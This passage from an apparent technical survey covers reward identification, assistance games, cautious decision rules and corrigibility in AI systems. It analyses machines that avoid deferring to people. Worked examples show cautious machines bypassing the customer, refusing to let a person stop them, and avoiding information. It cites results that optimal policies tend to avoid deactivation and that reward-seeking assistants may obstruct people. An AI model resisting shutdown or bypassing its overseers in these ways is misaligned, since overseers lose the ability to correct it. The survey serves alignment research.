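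If the machine can set R, it can estimate how much the customer values something. Suppose fish is worth between −10 and +10 to her, and the machine can pay or charge her for eating it, in units that she values at 1 each. It first offers fish for free. If she accepts, fish is worth at least 0 to her, and the machine next charges 5. If she accepts again, it charges 7.5, and if she refuses, 2.5. Each answer halves the range, so ten offers narrow it from 20 to about 0.02. Amin and colleagues construct tasks that run this search for every state at once. The number of demonstrations they need for an accuracy of ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are.

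The known prices fix the scale of the human's reward function, leaving only a constant added to every state ambiguous. In this construction, she always chooses between staying where she is and moving to one reference state, and the machine learns what each state is worth relative to that one. If the machine is off in the reference state, it learns the sign of U, which the off-switch game depends on. But the designer must be able to offer her that choice for every outcome that matters, including outcomes she has never experienced.

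When the machine can set prices but can't change the environment, the person's options must lead to sufficiently varied outcomes. In the café that sells only surprise lunches, setting prices on the two dishes won't help, because she still can't choose between them.

Usually the machine doesn't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, including one chosen by an adversary. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and if the proposal falls short of the best policy by more than ε, the person demonstrates what she wanted. Their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown reward parameters. In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

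This guarantee doesn't require the machine to identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the machine errs at most once, copies the person's demonstration and learns nothing more. It could handle surprise lunches for years without a mistake, then make one on the day the menu changes. The bound limits the number of mistakes, but it assumes that the person notices each one and can still correct the machine and carry on. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable for parking, but not for a machine whose plans are too complicated for her to judge.

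They point out that the original CIRL paper considers only a single environment, so the reward can remain unidentified even though the human is actively trying to teach it. They suggest combining CIRL's cooperative human with their own varied tasks.

### Watching people in different circumstances

A machine that can't set tasks may still be able to watch people whose circumstances differ. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is enough to identify the reward. They assume that everyone shares a reward function that depends only on the state and the action, and chooses with the same known kind of noise.

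Under these assumptions, one person's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, the shaping potential. A second person in a different environment, or with a different discount factor, brings a second set of unknowns, but both sets must produce the same reward function. With |S| states, this gives a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. For each action a, the system's matrix has a block of rows

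( I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ )

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities that the two people face when they take action a. One unknown always survives, because adding a constant to every reward changes nobody's behaviour. The two people therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition, but theirs is hard to check in practice.

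A second person can help in the earlier shaping example, where the original and shaped reward functions predict the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8. If she has γ = 0.8 and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the route through B 55% of the time under the original reward function and 31% under the shaped one, so watching her for long enough rules one of them out.

The assumption of a shared reward function is strong for several customers and weaker for the same customer on several days. The machine also has to know the transition probabilities. Small errors in these probabilities can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for when the machine has only estimates.

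They also prove that some rewards remain unidentified however many people the machine watches. Suppose some feature of the world changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does for a shopkeeper. Her choices may show that she sells umbrellas when it rains, but not how much she likes sunshine for its own sake, because she never has to give anything up for it. The machine doesn't need to know this while nobody can affect the weather, because her liking for sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every plan. Once a machine can change the weather, its ignorance can do harm. In Neth's example of a climate plan that turns the sky orange, the machine would have little past behaviour from which to learn how much people would mind, since nobody has ever been able to choose the sky's colour.

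The machine often does not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits two people also yields an optimal policy in a third environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the learner select the environments, aiming to find a reward function that works in new ones from as few demonstrations as possible. The paper provides the first guarantees on how many demonstrations this takes.

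### Letting the machine arrange the environment

From a person's point of view, an assistant's policy is part of the environment, so a new policy gives her a new environment to act in. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, use this to learn a shared reward function. In each episode, the assistant commits to a policy, the person sees it and responds, and the assistant observes her response.

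A single response from the human can provably be enough to identify the reward function, up to rescaling and shifting. This holds if she responds optimally and the machine's policies can produce any transition probabilities. The machine then has some policy to which her response fits only the true reward function, rescaled or shifted versions of it, and constant rewards, which fit any behaviour. The machine can't tell in advance which policy that is, but it can check any candidate reward function in a single episode.

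Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about transition probabilities is very strong. It is especially awkward for an off switch, because a machine that can give the human's actions any consequences can also make the switch do nothing.

A second result needs less control. The machine repeatedly picks a reward function that fits everything so far, acts on it and observes the response. Its average loss compared with the best joint policy goes to zero, provided that whenever a wrong reward function leads to a bad joint plan, at least one of the human's optimal responses would be a mistake under that function. This assumption excludes harmful ambiguity. For example, the result doesn't apply if θ₁ and θ₂ lead the machine to different orders but the customer would respond identically to all of them.

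In one of their experiments, a simulated human and a machine move a cart through a maze together. At each step, the machine unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the human chooses the direction. Only the human knows where the three rewards are. After a few episodes, the machine did much better than a learner that had seen responses to only one policy. When the human made Boltzmann-rational errors, further observations under the same policy still helped, but much less than observations under new ones.

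The people being observed may be uncooperative. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider cases such as rangers observing how poachers respond to their patrols. They prove that in some games, observing responses to a single fixed patrol can leave the rangers with a plan that falls short of the best by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. If the rangers instead vary their patrols to learn as much as possible, the shortfall after K observations is at most on the order of d/√K, so four times as many observations halve the bound. The bound assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of d known features and that the level of noise in the poachers' choices is known.

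Changing the questions a robot asks is easier than changing its environment. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that can tell which features of a task its human teacher conveyed poorly. It asks her to compare options that differ in those features and explains what to look at. In simulations with few questions, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Comparisons of this kind could separate fish from curry, but only if the robot's model includes the relevant feature.

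A machine may learn most from proposals that the user will probably reject. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* models a user who is more likely to reject a proposal the further it is from what she has now, because large changes are hard to evaluate. It proves that she is more likely to reject than accept the proposals that reveal most about this difficulty. In its illustration, she is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2, but proposals are most informative at a distance of about 3, where she rejects roughly five in six. A machine that plans ahead therefore has a reason to make proposals she will probably reject, until it knows how she evaluates them.

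### Actions that carry a message

In all these methods, the human acts as she would for her own purposes. She can also choose actions to teach the robot, as in the office-supplies game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which she acts partly to teach and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which the robot can learn everything it needs to know from one such action.

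In their block-building game, the human's first block fits both shapes, wide and tall. The robot then puts a second block on top, which also fits both. Two blocks remain, and the human places one before the robot places the other. Both belong at the side for the wide shape, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

| Human's block, then robot's | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
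|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Consider first a literal robot, which assumes that she builds as if she were alone. A perfectly rational person who wanted the wide shape would have to play "side". If she wanted the tall shape, either block could come first, so the robot expects "side" half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability for the wide shape. When it sees "side", Bayes' rule gives

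P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is an upper bound on the robot's belief in the wide shape. If the robot expects her to make some mistakes, its belief is lower. That belief can never reach 1 unless it started there, because someone who wants the tall shape might also have played "side".

The robot then picks its own block. If the person has played "side", the robot's belief in the wide shape moves from b to p = 2b/(1 + b). Playing "side" is then worth 2p and "top" is worth 2(1 − p), so the robot plays "side" only if p is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the robot's belief rises only to 1/3, and it completes the tall shape by putting its block on top. If she plays "top" instead, the robot is sure that she wants the tall shape and completes it by putting its block at the side. A person who wants the wide shape has no move that prevents this,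 even though the robot is uncertain, updates correctly and has the right goal among its candidates.

A robot that expects signalling escapes this by reasoning through two imagined players. It imagines a literal robot that usually picks the better reply but sometimes errs, and a human who knows how that robot will respond. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, that robot replies to "side" with "side" about 34% of the time, and to "top" with "top" about 12% of the time. The human's expected payoffs are then:

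| What she wants | If she plays "side" | If she plays "top" |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to play "top", since the imagined robot is less likely to spoil it. Only someone who wants the wide shape then plays "side". The real robot expects the human to reason this way, so it takes "side" to mean wide and "top" to mean tall. The human gets the full payoff of 2 whichever shape they want. This works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

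The imagined robot's errors are essential here. If it never erred and b were below 1/3, both moves would be equally good for the human whichever shape she wanted, so her move would not reveal her preference. If it errs very rarely, the difference in value between the moves is tiny. To play "top" 99 times in 100, a human who wants the tall shape needs a β of about 10 when the imagined robot's β is 1, but about 1,800 when the robot's is 10. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their main result for the limit of perfect rationality, where the human acts on any difference, however small.

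Their theorem has two further conditions. No two goals can share a best signalling move. Each of those moves, followed by the right reply from the robot, must also achieve as much as the pair could have achieved if the robot had known the goal from the start. One round of this reasoning then gives the best pair of strategies for the whole game, and a computer can find it in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human moves and robot moves.

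The office-supplies game meets neither condition. It has a continuum of possible goals but only three moves for the human. The person with θ = 0.49 also gives up 0.02 in reward to teach the machine. The theorem doesn't cover moves that are best for several goals at once, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such partial signals to later work.

A signal could separate θ₁ from θ₂ even in the café that sells only surprise lunches. The customer could skip lunch, giving up a value of 1, to tell the machine that she likes curry, and the machine could order curry for her once the menu allowed it. Her orders failed to identify her tastes only because she ordered as if nobody were watching. But skipping lunch could just as well mean that she likes fish, if both sides followed that convention. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* also warns that such an equilibrium may not be unique. Lazarski and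 Fernández Fisac choose between conventions by starting from what the human would do alone. That doesn't help in the café, because the customer would order the surprise lunch under either reward function.

### People who are not signalling

A robot that expects signals can misread someone who isn't sending any. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that expects teaching does worse with a human who acts only for herself than a literal robot does with a human who teaches. In the block game with b = 0.2, perfectly rational players get these average payoffs:

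| | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that expects signals | 1.2 | 2 |

The loss in the lower left falls on people who want the tall shape. Half of them happen to put their block at the side, and the robot takes this as a signal and builds the wide shape. With these numbers, the robot that expects signals does better on average only if more than half of the people signal.

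Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the signalling robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of the human is inaccurate. The block game supports this. Someone who wants the wide shape gets it even if she has never heard of signalling, because "side" is her only sensible move. Someone who wants the tall shape can always get it once she has learned to play "top". With the literal robot, no one can get the wide shape, whatever they learn. This is a good reason to prefer the signalling robot if being able to correct the robot matters more than the average payoff.

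They add that their approach reduces the overconfidence of literal robots. That is less convincing, because in the limit their robot becomes certain after a single block, and it may be certain of the wrong shape if the human wasn't signalling. They also use "corrigible" more narrowly than most of the literature on shutdown, to mean that a person can steer the robot towards any goal on its list. The game has no off switch, and once the robot is certain of the goal, it no longer has uncertainty as a reason to accept one.

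### Doing well without identifying the reward

A designer could give up on learning the reward function and ask only that the human and the machine do well together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* takes this approach. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference that only she sees. She acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The measure of success is their assistance regret:

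regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward they earned)

α is the fraction of the best result that the pair aims for. The paper provides efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair of policies would have earned 0.9 per round, the algorithms' average approaches at least 0.57. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human use a series of actions to tell the assistant which policy to use, the regret grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

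The limit of 63% comes from computation. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ combinations of human and assistant policies, about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching them all by treating an assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each containing a human action and the assistant's response. The human then uses whichever pair best suits her current preference. Each added pair raises the total reward by less as the set grows, and for problems with such diminishing returns, known methods efficiently guarantee 63% of the best result. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to have none.

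The assistant sees only the human's action before it responds, but afterwards it sees the reward they earned. In the café, the machine would order fish once, see +10 or −8, and know which reward function was the customer's. The guarantee is therefore less promising for an unidentified reward than it looks, even though it is stated without reference to identification.

Without that number, the guarantee fails. After rescaling, the dish she likes is worth 1 and the other 0. If she behaves identically under θ₁ and θ₂, the machine's orders can't depend on which is true, so its average reward across the two cases is one half. In at least one case, then, it earns at most one half, which is less than the guaranteed 63%. If the machine asked her for a rating, her answer would be more behaviour rather than the reward itself, and the machine would need a model of how she rates things to interpret it.

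The guarantee has two other conditions. The human must also follow an algorithm, one that plans for both players and changes course only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. And the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the first round, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that persuades its user to want fish. The paper shows that there are fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn if preferences can respond to what it has done.

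### People who are still learning what they like

The customer may not know her own tastes yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out which options are good. She sees the reward of each choice, while the observer sees only the choices.

Suppose the observer knows only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always choosing the best option goes to zero. The observer can do about as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is the best one. But no method is sure to recover how much each option is worth to her, and the error may never shrink. If she ends up ordering fish almost every day, curry could be nearly as good as fish, or it could be terrible. Predicting her choice is enough for an assistant that only has to order her usual lunch, but it may not be enough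 for one that must decide whether to make a risky new order without asking her, because that decision depends on how much she would lose if the order were wrong.

The observer can learn more if the person's choices become Boltzmann-rational with a known β as her own estimates improve. How often she chooses each option then reveals the options' relative values. If β = 1 and she keeps ordering fish three times as often as curry, fish is worth about 1.1 more to her. These frequencies don't fix the zero point, so the paper assumes that the rewards add up to a known total. When choices lead from one state to another, its method recovers Q-values, so the underlying rewards can still be ambiguous because of potential-based shaping.

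### What computers can solve

Many of these results concern small games or idealised people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that computers can find good strategies for much larger assistance games. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20.

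A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, and uses the predictions to plan ahead. In simulation, its assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

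Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant trained with PPO only for the blocks it placed, to make the training signal less noisy. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The corrections worked because each one revealed something about the house, and because the network had learned from many examples in which the true goal was known. The researchers could always check what a participant wanted because they had given each one a blueprint. No equivalent exists for what people want from a machine that can do entirely new things. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a written task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The written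 task would serve as the blueprint, but the judge would have to rely on its own assumptions about any preference the task left out.

Their work also tests the models of human behaviour that the identification results depend on. After five minutes, a simulated builder trained to be roughly Boltzmann-rational had finished 96% of a house on average, while real people had finished 42%. It was also by far the worst of eight models at predicting what people would do next. The best predictor imitated recordings of five people. The model they chose to train their assistant with combined imitation with planning, and it predicted people almost as well while building at a speed similar to theirs. A designer who replaces Boltzmann rationality with a model like this gets better predictions, but can no longer rely on theorems that assume Boltzmann-rational choices.

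## Choosing actions when the ambiguity cannot be removed

Even with well-chosen tasks and questions, several reward functions may fit everything the human does, and the machine has to act without knowing which one is hers. So far it has maximised expected value, which gives it no reason to defer to a human whose answer is uninformative. A designer might hope that a more cautious rule would make it defer.

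### Four rules for one order

The order of fish is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Suppose the customer allows the order half the time, whichever reward function she has. The table shows how the machine's options score under four rules. Regret is how much less an option yields than the best option under the same reward function, so lower is better in that row. The scores for deferring are averages over her two possible answers.

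| Rule | Order fish | Switch off | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | Order |
| Worst case | −8 | 0 | −4 | Switch off |
| Largest regret | 8 | 10 | 5 | Defer (order, if deferring is not an option) |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −6.0 | 0 | −3.0 | Switch off |

The two rules that switch the machine off give up an expected gain of 2.8. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so the machine would not order fish even if the chance that she dislikes it were one in a million. The standard-deviation rule is less extreme, and the machine orders fish once the chance that she likes it is above about 82%.

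Switching off differs from deferring to the customer. If she were rational and informed, deferring would be worth 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Its worst case would match that of switching off, so the worst-case rule would give the machine no reason to ask her. If she might let even one bad order through, the rule would rank switching off strictly higher. The rule makes the machine idle even when a human could have raised its expected payoff to 6.

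A cautious machine may also resist shutdown if shutdown is risky. Suppose the machine assigns 1% probability to a third reward function, under which the customer has a medical need to eat soon, so fish is worth +10 and missing lunch −20. The worst case is now −8 for ordering and −20 for switching off, so a machine following the worst-case rule bypasses her and orders the fish.

The regret rule ranks ordering above switching off, because the largest regret is 8 for ordering and 10 for switching off, but it ranks deferring highest. Her answer is still uninformative, so deferring helps only because it works as a coin toss, which spreads the possible loss over both reward functions. A machine with its own coin could order fish with probability 5/9, which lowers the largest regret to 4.4 without needing her. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the best worst-case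 policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The advantage of deferring also disappears if the machine calculates regret after she has answered, because she might then have stopped an order worth 10.

### The choice of a reference point

The idea of planning cautiously under an uncertain reward appears earlier in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, she writes rewards for grass, dirt and a target, and tests her robot on maps that contain nothing else. Then the robot meets lava. Any reward for lava would have led to the same driving on the test maps, so the robot should regard that reward as unknown.

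The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample, instead of averaging over the possible rewards. It avoided the lava in simple versions of the task, but all the methods did much worse when the robot relied on a classifier trained only on the three familiar types to identify the terrain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that this kind of planning depends on a reference point. The table gives switching off the value 0 under both reward functions. If fish has the value 0 under both instead, and the differences stay the same, switching off is worth −10 under θ₁ and +8 under θ₂. The customer's preferences haven't changed, but the worst case is now 0 for ordering and −10 for switching off, so the worst-case rule favours ordering fish. The standard-deviation rule also switches to ordering, which scores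 0 compared with −11.6 for switching off. Expected value and regret rank the two options as before.

Both rules that switched the machine off did so because the designer had made switching off the reference point. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* could use its starting position as its reference point, which makes it tend to stay put when unsure, or the average of what it encountered in training, which makes it tend to repeat familiar behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* reports that the second worked best in its tests, but expects the right choice to depend on the situation.

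The worst-case and regret rules don't use the designer's prior odds of 0.6 to 0.4, which seems to be an advantage, but they need a limit on the possible rewards. The customer's orders of surprise lunches show only that fish and curry are worth 1 on average, so fish could be worth a million and curry almost minus a million, or the reverse. Without a limit, ordering and switching off both have unlimited regret. If every dish is worth between −10 and +10, fish is worth between −8 and +10, and these two extremes are the values used in the example. Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows what bias a particular limit introduces, and that the policy with the smallest maximum regret is generally hard to compute.

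### Caution in practice

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a cautious rule in a small grid. The machine knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest route to the goal from the bottom right corner. It has seen one demonstration, which fits either crossing that tile or going round it. If the machine uses average rewards, the route across the tile is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the uncertain reward, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so it takes the detour.

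If the machine subtracted only one standard deviation, the route across the tile would be worth about 5.35, slightly more than the detour. The designer has to choose how much to subtract, and no demonstration can reveal the right amount. The machine also goes round the tile without asking anyone what is on it.

Bajgar and colleagues tested a cautious policy in 100 random grids, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The cautious policy maximises conditional value at risk, here the average result over the worst tenth of the reward functions in the posterior. Compared with planning on average rewards, it lowered the expected score from 106.4 to 89.6 and raised the worst-tenth score only from 49.0 to 49.7. With a slower method that samples the posterior more accurately, caution lowered the expected score from 112.1 to 107.7 and raised the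 worst-tenth score from 59.9 to 62.1. Caution therefore offers a better trade-off when the machine's uncertainty is estimated accurately.

Designers can also combine the two goals. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lets the user set how much weight the machine gives the average result relative to the worst cases, and reports better overall performance than putting all the weight on either one. In the fish example, with the worst tenth as the measure of risk, the machine orders when the average gets more than about 74% of the weight.

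A cautious machine can end up repeating familiar behaviour instead of shutting down. Suppose it can order fish or curry, whose values are swapped under θ₁ and θ₂. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss is worth 1 on average under both reward functions. Under the worst-case rule, that is better than switching off, so the machine recreates the surprise lunch. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses this tendency by measuring regret against the person who demonstrated the task. The machine imitates her where it is unsure of the reward and tries to improve on her where it is confident.

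That is sensible while the familiar behaviour is still available and good enough, but it gives up whatever the machine could have gained from the new menu. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their robot, which would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected the key to solving this would be to use the posterior to ask the designer further questions, but that cannot help when no answer can distinguish between the rewards.

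### A limit on every rule

No rule can guarantee a small loss if the machine must allow for every possible reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for machines whose reward signal may be wrong. One of their examples is a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to a human of unknown rationality by treating her behaviour as a corrupted signal of her reward.

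The proof uses reversed rewards. Take any reward function R with values between 0 and 1. The reversed function 1 − R is also possible, with a corruption that makes the machine see exactly the same signals. The machine therefore behaves the same way in both cases. Over t steps, let M and m be the highest and lowest total rewards that any policy could earn under R, and let G be what the machine earns. Its regrets are

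M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under 1 − R

These add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

Suppose fish is worth either +10 or −10. Ordering it and switching off each risk a regret of 10, and choosing between them with a fair coin halves the worst-case expected regret to 5. If fish is instead worth +10 or −8, ordering with probability 5/9 and otherwise switching off lowers it to about 4.4, slightly less than half of 10. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine has ruled out −10, the exact reverse of +10.

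Because of the bound, a designer who assumes nothing about how behaviour relates to reward cannot guarantee small regret under every reward function. The bound doesn't measure how likely a large regret is, so a machine could still do well under all the reward functions that people find plausible and badly only under absurd ones. The bound also doesn't make all rules equally good, since a rule that halves the worst-case regret can still differ greatly from others in its average result.

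Everitt and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to state assumptions precisely. They suggest that designers might guarantee that the signal is correct in some states, such as when the machine is back in the laboratory, and assume a limit on how many other states are corrupt. For an off switch, the equivalent would be a set of situations in which the designer is sure that a press means what it appears to mean. Everitt and colleagues prove that even under assumptions of this kind, Bayesian machines can have almost the maximum regret. They propose giving the machine richer data, or having it choose at random among options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. Random choice helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

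### Waiting for the reward to be revealed

A machine that expects to learn the reward later has a reason not to commit itself now. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as a delayed-specification assistance game. The human reveals her whole reward function at a random time, and until then the machine can learn nothing about it. They prove that the best policy balances the average reward it collects while waiting against its ability to serve whichever reward function she reveals.

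If she has a fixed chance p of revealing the reward at each step, the machine should act before the revelation as if its reward in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the average of the possible rewards in s. V̄(s) is the average, over the same reward functions, of the best total the machine could achieve from s if it knew which one was true.

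In the café, suppose the machine can order one lunch, and the menu offers fish and curry. Ordering fish now is worth 2.8. If the machine waits for the customer to reveal her tastes, it can then order the right dish, worth 10 before discounting. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth

10 × 0.9p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

This is 4.7 if p is 10% and 0.8 if p is 1%. The machine waits if p is above about 4.3% and otherwise orders fish.

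If the reward is never revealed, p is zero and the machine orders fish. Turner and colleagues conclude more generally that as the expected wait grows without limit, the machine can't do better than maximise the average reward. A machine that wrongly believed p to be 10% would wait forever, and the customer would get no lunch. If it were unsure whether she could reveal her tastes at all, her silence would gradually lower its estimate of p until it ordered. The model therefore supports caution while the ignorance is temporary, but not when no evidence will ever separate the rewards.

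Turner and colleagues tested an existing method that penalises a machine for changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. In one small grid, the machine could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way to its target. In another, it could bump into a person. The machine learned the intended goal at step 10 of 20. Across 1,000 random goals, the method beat an ordinary machine 78% of the time in the first grid but only 49% in the second. It did far better than the ordinary machine when the intended goal penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when they reversed that goal. This makes the method useful when a designer may have got the goal's sign wrong, provided that someone later finds out.

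The concern for future options that makes a machine leave the crate alone can also make it avoid being switched off. In the model, the machine cannot prevent the human from revealing the reward, but Turner and colleagues warn that a machine sharing an environment with people might stop them from correcting it or move out of their reach. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, because staying on keeps more options available.

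### Machines that avoid information

A machine that does not maximise expected value also loses the guarantee of Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff. Neth, drawing on work by the philosopher Lara Buchak and others, points out that this guarantee can fail for machines that are averse to risk or lack precise probabilities. Such machines may avoid learning what people want, and then have no incentive to defer to them.

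Buchak's theory values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the machine squares the probability, which makes it cautious. Ordering fish is then worth

−8 + 0.6² × 18 = −1.52

so the machine prefers to switch off, worth 0. Now suppose it can follow the advice of a customer who errs one time in three. It would get −8 with probability 0.133, nothing with probability 0.467 and +10 with probability 0.4. The plan is worth

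−8 + 0.867² × 8 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.39

The machine switches off instead of asking her. If it asked and she said yes, its probability that she likes fish would rise to 0.75, ordering would be worth 2.1, and it would order. But it evaluates the whole plan, including that order, before asking, and at that point the risk that her yes is misleading outweighs the benefit. A machine that maximised expected value would defer to her, because deferring is worth 2.93 and ordering at once is worth 2.8.

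The cautious machine ends up switched off in this case, which may seem harmless, but the same numbers can also describe a machine that won't stop. Suppose continuing its usual routine is worth 0 for certain, while stopping is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The cautious machine now chooses to continue rather than let a person who errs one time in three decide whether it should stop.

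Machines with imprecise probabilities can avoid information for a different reason. Suppose a machine assigns probability 0.6 to the customer liking fish, but has no idea how likely she is to be perverse and always do the opposite of what she wants. It considers every probability of perversity from 0 to 1, and judges each option by the least favourable one. Ordering fish at once is worth 2.8 whatever that probability is, because being perverse doesn't change whether she likes fish.

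If the machine asks her first, either answer could mean that she certainly likes fish or that she certainly doesn't. Its worst-case estimate of the value of ordering then becomes −8, so it switches off and gets 0. The machine can calculate beforehand that asking would lower its payoff from 2.8 to 0 whatever she said. Committing to follow her answer is no better, since the result is worth −3.2 if she is perverse, so the machine orders without asking her.

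A designer could respond by not building such machines. Neth considers this reasonable but adds that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that act for them to be sensitive to both as well.

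## Securing shutdown without relying on uncertainty about the reward

None of these cautious rules gives a machine a dependable reason to defer when the human's answer is uninformative. A designer can instead make shutdown a separate requirement that holds whatever the machine believes about the reward. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five conditions. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal, which the paper calls untrusted because it is only the programmers' first attempt.

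Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about the goal would be enough to secure shutdown. A machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, but doesn't know what produces it, would in their example study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The mistake is in the rule for learning the goal, and the machine has no uncertainty about that rule. They also reject penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, comparing them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A penalty only gives the machine a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

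### Compensating the machine for shutdown

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set. If the machine expects a reward of 2.8 from carrying on and 1 from shutdown, it gains by preventing people from shutting it down. If shutdown is worth 5, it gains by getting people to shut it down, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. If the AI were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to seize the detonator.

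Soares and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let U_N be the normal utility, U_S a utility that rewards shutting down, and a₁ the machine's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Without a press, the machine receives U_N. After a press, it receives U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term adds the utility the machine would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The press and no-press branches then have the same expected value, E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Soares and colleagues prove that this machine shuts down after a press and that it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of one. Before a press, it acts like an ordinary machine that assigns zero probability to a press.

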